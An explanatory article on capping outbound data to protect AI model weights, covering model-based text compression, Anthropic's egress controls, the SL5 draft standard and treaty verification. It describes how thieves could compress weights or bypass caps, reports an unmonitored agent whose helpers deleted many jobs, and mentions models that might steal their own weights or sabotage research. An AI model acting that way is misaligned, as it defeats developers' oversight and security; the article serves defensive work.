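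The lead researcher wrote in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that the method is "not ready to be put into production" and that errors would have to be detectable. He estimated that, if it always worked, it could increase the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from one day to 250 days. Sixteenfold compression of the weights would reduce that to about 16 days.

### What the two zones cost to run

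The scheme fails unless both copies of the weaker model calculate the same probabilities. Armstrong et al. give the example of one processor calculating 0.3333334 and another 0.33333333. The decoder can then pick the wrong token. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) explains that the error spreads because the wrong token becomes part of the context for every later prediction. An arithmetic decoder therefore can't tolerate the few mismatched tokens that inference verification can. Many earlier experiments avoided the problem by compressing and decompressing on the same machine.

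Matching hardware and software helps, as it does with verification. *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression* (2026) uses software whose results don't depend on how many requests a processor is handling. Armstrong et al. instead round the model's scores before coding to remove tiny differences.

A third approach sends a few extra bits to keep the copies in agreement. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports a test of this on transcripts of the question exchanges, where the text took 0.75 bits per token, against a theoretical minimum of 0.45. The same overhead would make ordinary chats about a fifth larger. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (Hu and Tang, 2026) describes a method that can tolerate large differences if they follow a known structure.

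The second model also needs processors. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a top speed of 181 kB of text per second on one Nvidia A100 processor, using a model with half a billion parameters. A site that writes 500 billion tokens a day, or about 2 TB of raw text, would need around 130 such processors to compress it. A model the size of Mistral-7B might need nearly 2,000. A site with 100,000 processors could spare that many, but they would be a serious expense for a small site.

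Decompression is probably slower than compression. The inner copy has the finished answer and can check many tokens at once, but the outer copy must decode each token before it can predict the next. The outer zone therefore needs about as much computation as generating the answers with the weaker model would take.

Customers also expect to see an answer appear as the model writes it, which means sending many small messages. Ten compressed tokens take about 14 bits, but standard internet headers add at least 320 bits to each message. Greenblatt proposed bundling ten tokens from each of 128 answers into one message. At 1.4 bits per token, the bundle holds about 1,800 bits, so the headers make up about 15 percent of the total. He envisioned a custom network protocol with even less overhead, which the operator would have to write and secure.

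Compression puts complicated software next to a control valued mainly for its simplicity, so the operator should enforce the cap on the link itself, separately from the compression. A bug in the encoder could then interrupt service or garble answers, but it couldn't let out more data than the cap allows.

Thieves can use the same compression methods. At 1.4 bits per token, 100,000 words of stolen research notes shrink from 600 kB to about 25 kB, so lowering the cap to match compressed output does not protect such documents any better.

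### Why media and files gain less

Text from one language model compresses well because another language model can predict most of it. Photos, music and video, however, usually leave a datacenter in formats such as JPEG and MP3, which have already removed much of what is predictable. *HyperZip* (2026) cites research in which language models compressed images and audio better than PNG and FLAC. But PNG and FLAC are lossless, and their files are usually much larger than JPEGs or MP3s, so this result doesn't show that a service could shrink the files it normally sends.

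A 1.5 MB image uses as much of the cap as about 8 million tokens of compressed text. Karvonen suggested placing weak models on both sides of the boundary to compress and rebuild images and audio, but he gave no measurements.

Files vary more in how well they compress. Source code compresses like text, and the chats about code and technical subjects compressed to a ratio of 0.10 with the right adapter. Encrypted backups look random, so no model can predict them well enough to compress them. Some text is just as unpredictable. If a customer asks for a million random digits, each one takes about 3.3 bits even after compression, so the operator should count compressed bits instead of tokens against tenants' quotas.

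## Who uses or recommends these limits?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced outbound data limits in May 2025 to protect its model weights, but it didn't announce how low they were. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, recommends a stricter limit in its draft standard, a hardware cap that would prevent theft even if nobody noticed the attempt. Under the US government's general catalogue of security controls, organisations should prevent exfiltration and test their ability to do so, but the catalogue doesn't set a rate.

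### What Anthropic announced in 2025

Anthropic introduced the limits with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It applied these protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without the filters that block requests for help with such weapons.

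Anthropic's ASL-3 involved more than 100 security controls, many of which the company described as established practice at other security-conscious organisations. It singled out "egress bandwidth controls" as more specific to protecting model weights. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, other security systems can block the traffic. In its longer report, Anthropic called the bandwidth controls experimental and preliminary.

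Anthropic said only that it had put preliminary limits in place by May 2025 and that the work had improved its monitoring. It expected the rates to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal model weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. So the May 2025 limits were not yet that low.

Neither document gives a rate, a daily quota or an expected response time, and these numbers determine how much protection the limits provide. Anthropic's description would fit a cap of either 1 Gbit/s or 10 Mbit/s. A thief who had compressed a 3 TB model sixteenfold could send it out in 25 minutes at the higher rate, but would need 1.7 days at the lower one.

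Anthropic also published no test results for the limits. It says that it simulated attacks to find gaps in its controls, and that outside auditors suggested important improvements to the initial ASL-3 design. It has a good reason to keep some details secret, since a thief who knew how much traffic triggered an alarm could stay below that level. But without a rate or a test result, outsiders can't judge whether the limits would slow or stop a theft.

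ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and most other attackers, including state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. A rate cap might slow the excluded attackers too, because it applies to whoever sends the data, but they are also the most likely to be able to disable or bypass the limiter.

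### What Anthropic has said since

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put egress bandwidth controls first in a list of ten notable protections for model weights. It said they made theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". This is a weaker claim than the goal it set in 2025, and in the list Anthropic doesn't give a rate or say whether it has reached that goal.

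Some of the other controls on the list could close routes around a cap. One blocks writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter. Without it, a thief might copy the weights to another account with the same cloud provider, and the copy might never cross the capped link. Another rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a stolen password alone is not enough to carry them out.

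Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. It again lists egress bandwidth limits among ten controls, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that summarises the 186-page document for security specialists. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which six, so readers can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have a known weakness.

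According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic acknowledged that neither it nor any other leading AI developer could yet withstand sophisticated insiders or states with novel attack methods. It also expects weight theft to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to misuse or copy a model through ordinary access. Anthropic is also adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. A cap on outbound data at one site does not protect copies of the weights at another, so each new site needs its own cap.

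The August report also describes a detection failure, which matters because Anthropic's goal for the limits depends on noticing a theft in time. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and automated monitoring covered neither the agent nor the helpers it started. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. A slow upload would not have caused such obvious damage, though network alarms might still have caught it, since they don't depend on records of what an agent was doing.

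Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

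Like the allowlists described earlier, blocking traffic by default limits where data can go but not how much can leave. The post doesn't mention a rate or volume limit, so it adds no evidence about how tight Anthropic's bandwidth controls have become.

### From capped networks to isolated ones

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to move its model weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and that bandwidth limits were a step in that direction. By May 2026, early discussions had left the company sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals.

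It nevertheless built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices, mostly to measure how much these practices would reduce productivity. In October 2026, it reported that it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but that it had put less effort into matching physical security. A model in an isolated environment still has to send its answers somewhere, so the environment would probably need a narrow, controlled link, which could have a rate cap.

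Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether answers from its live service come from a specific set of weights. This resembles the inference verification described earlier, but Anthropic has not said how much hidden data could get past the prototype.

As part of this work, it began cryptographically signing all the text that its models send between internal systems. The signatures have exposed one rare, harmless fault. They can show that someone changed an answer after the system signed it, but not that an attacker hid data in it beforehand.

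### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic's models also run on services operated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said such partners must have equivalent security controls. Its examples include audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access to models, but not bandwidth limits.

An outside critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. In the policy, Anthropic promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and a cloud company could have such a team. With an executive's support, the team could get physical access to the machines that run Claude and extract the weights. The critic considered such a theft unlikely but thought Anthropic had promised more protection than it could provide.

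Anthropic staff replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every cloud environment. One staff member regarded people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights as insiders, whom the policy excludes. He believed Anthropic was well protected against people with only physical access. Another participant argued that well-built cloud systems don't let the provider's employees read customers' data, even if they can enter the building. The critic responded that attackers with unlimited physical access have often defeated such hardware.

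In the February 2026 report, Anthropic still excludes insiders with access to "systems that process model weights", without specifying whether a cloud provider's employees count. A rate cap would offer little protection in the critic's scenario, because a team inside the building could carry the weights out on a drive, and the cloud provider might also control the equipment that enforces the cap.

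### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 draft is meant to defend against attackers that ASL-3 excludes. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of the five levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. A system at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to 1,000 people spending years on the attack, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion.

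Version 0.1 of the draft, from March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

The draft would place the weight enclaves inside a larger SL5 network, which can connect several buildings, including offices, but has no connection to outside networks. A hardware cap would limit what leaves each enclave for the larger network. To steal the weights remotely, a thief would have to get them past the cap and then out of the isolated network.

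The draft is also meant to protect research, software and model outputs that could help a rival build a similar model. Many of these are small enough to leave under the cap, so isolating the larger network matters more for them.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the enclave's output under the cap. The operator could remove a model's reasoning text, combine results before sending them, or extract only the necessary information. The strongest model could also write a high-level plan for an experiment, and weaker models outside the enclave could carry it out. A plan of 2,000 tokens takes about 4 kB, while the resulting programs and logs might take many megabytes.

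Transfers too large for the cap would travel on encrypted physical media. The operator would also monitor the volume and pattern of traffic and look for hidden data. The cap is meant to limit the loss if those defences fail.

### How tight the SL5 cap might have to be

The draft recommends that each organisation choose a limit that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. It sets no rate itself, and an appendix lists specific thresholds among the open questions.

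A rough calculation shows that the goal is demanding. Suppose a 3 TB model stays valuable for a year, and a thief compresses it sixteenfold, to about 190 GB. To prevent the thief from copying it within that year, even by using the whole connection undetected, the cap would have to be about 510 MB a day, or 48 kbit/s. At two bytes per token, this allows about 260 million tokens a day. If a tenth of the tokens on OpenAI's API are output, as estimated earlier, that API alone produces more than 8,000 times as much.

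Such a low cap could not support a mass-market service, but the draft's SL5 network isn't meant for one. The network has no publicly accessible components and is intended mainly for a company whose AI systems are close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to get more of its models' value from internal research than from customers.

Even internal research might exceed the limit. The 20 or so AI safety researchers in the informal survey mentioned earlier sent out about 0.7 GB a day in total, so 510 MB a day would be enough for about 15 people. Compressing text tenfold would raise this to about 150. An automated research programme might run thousands of agents, so most of their exchanges with the protected model would have to stay inside the enclave.

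The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes a thief could fill the connection for a year. That would block legitimate work, and someone would notice. If the thief had to hide in 1 percent of the traffic, the cap could rise to about 51 GB a day. But an operator who chose the higher cap would depend on staff to notice a thief who used more of the traffic, so the cap would no longer prevent theft by itself.

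Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models that might sabotage research or steal their own weights as insider threats. They argue that defences against states would cover much of this threat, but leave measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions of the draft. The cap would slow a model that tried to copy out its weights, but would not stop it from quietly corrupting an experiment.

The contributors the task force thanks include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO, and a former CISO of Google DeepMind. According to the draft, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement doesn't show that their companies have adopted a cap like the one it proposes.

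### The NIST control behind the draft

The SL5 draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards body. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce both requirements of the relevant control, SC-7(10), in full. An organisation must prevent the exfiltration of information and conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses.

To meet the first requirement, NIST suggests techniques such as disconnecting unneeded network links, checking that messages follow the expected format, looking for hidden data, and watching for unusual volumes or types of traffic. Watching for unusual volumes comes closest to a rate limit, but it only detects excess traffic. An organisation could therefore follow SC-7(10) without capping its outbound data. Anthropic, for example, says that its security programme incorporates standards from SP 800-53, but that alone does not show whether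 it uses a cap.

The SL5 draft adds the hardware cap to this control as supplementary guidance. It doesn't say how often organisations should run the tests.

The testing requirement could still help an operator that has a cap. Staff could try to send a file of random data as large as the compressed weights through every route out of the protected zone, and record how long it took and when the security team noticed. This would reveal forgotten connections and exceptions that let data bypass the cap. It would also measure the team's response time, which the operator needs to choose a safe rate.

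### Bandwidth caps for verifying treaties

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using similar bandwidth caps to check that countries are keeping an agreement to restrict the training of large AI models. It suggests dividing AI chips into groups of, for example, 128. Chips could exchange data quickly within a group, but the group's connection to the outside would be slow. That connection would carry enough data for a trained model to answer questions in text, but not enough for many groups to train one large model together efficiently.

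A company that caps its own outbound data to protect model weights wants the cap to work, while an outsider or insider tries to defeat it. Under a treaty, the country that operates the chips might be the one trying to cheat, so inspectors would need physical access to the chips and continuing surveillance, though they wouldn't need to see the operator's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the method promising because it would probably require only minor changes to existing technology.

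The two uses also need different thresholds, because training requires repeated transfers while theft requires only one. Under a cap of about 220 Mbit/s, sending 1 TB would take ten hours. If groups of chips had to exchange that much after each of 10,000 training steps, the transfers would take more than 11 years. A thief who had compressed a 1 TB model sixteenfold could send it out in under 40 minutes.

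Better training methods could reduce the protection a treaty cap provides. Lidin and colleagues cut the traffic between their training sites about 4,400-fold. The same reduction would shrink the 11 years of transfers to about 23 hours. The treaty proposal lists progress in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. Inspectors might have to keep lowering the cap as methods improved, until it interfered with the text output it was supposed to allow.
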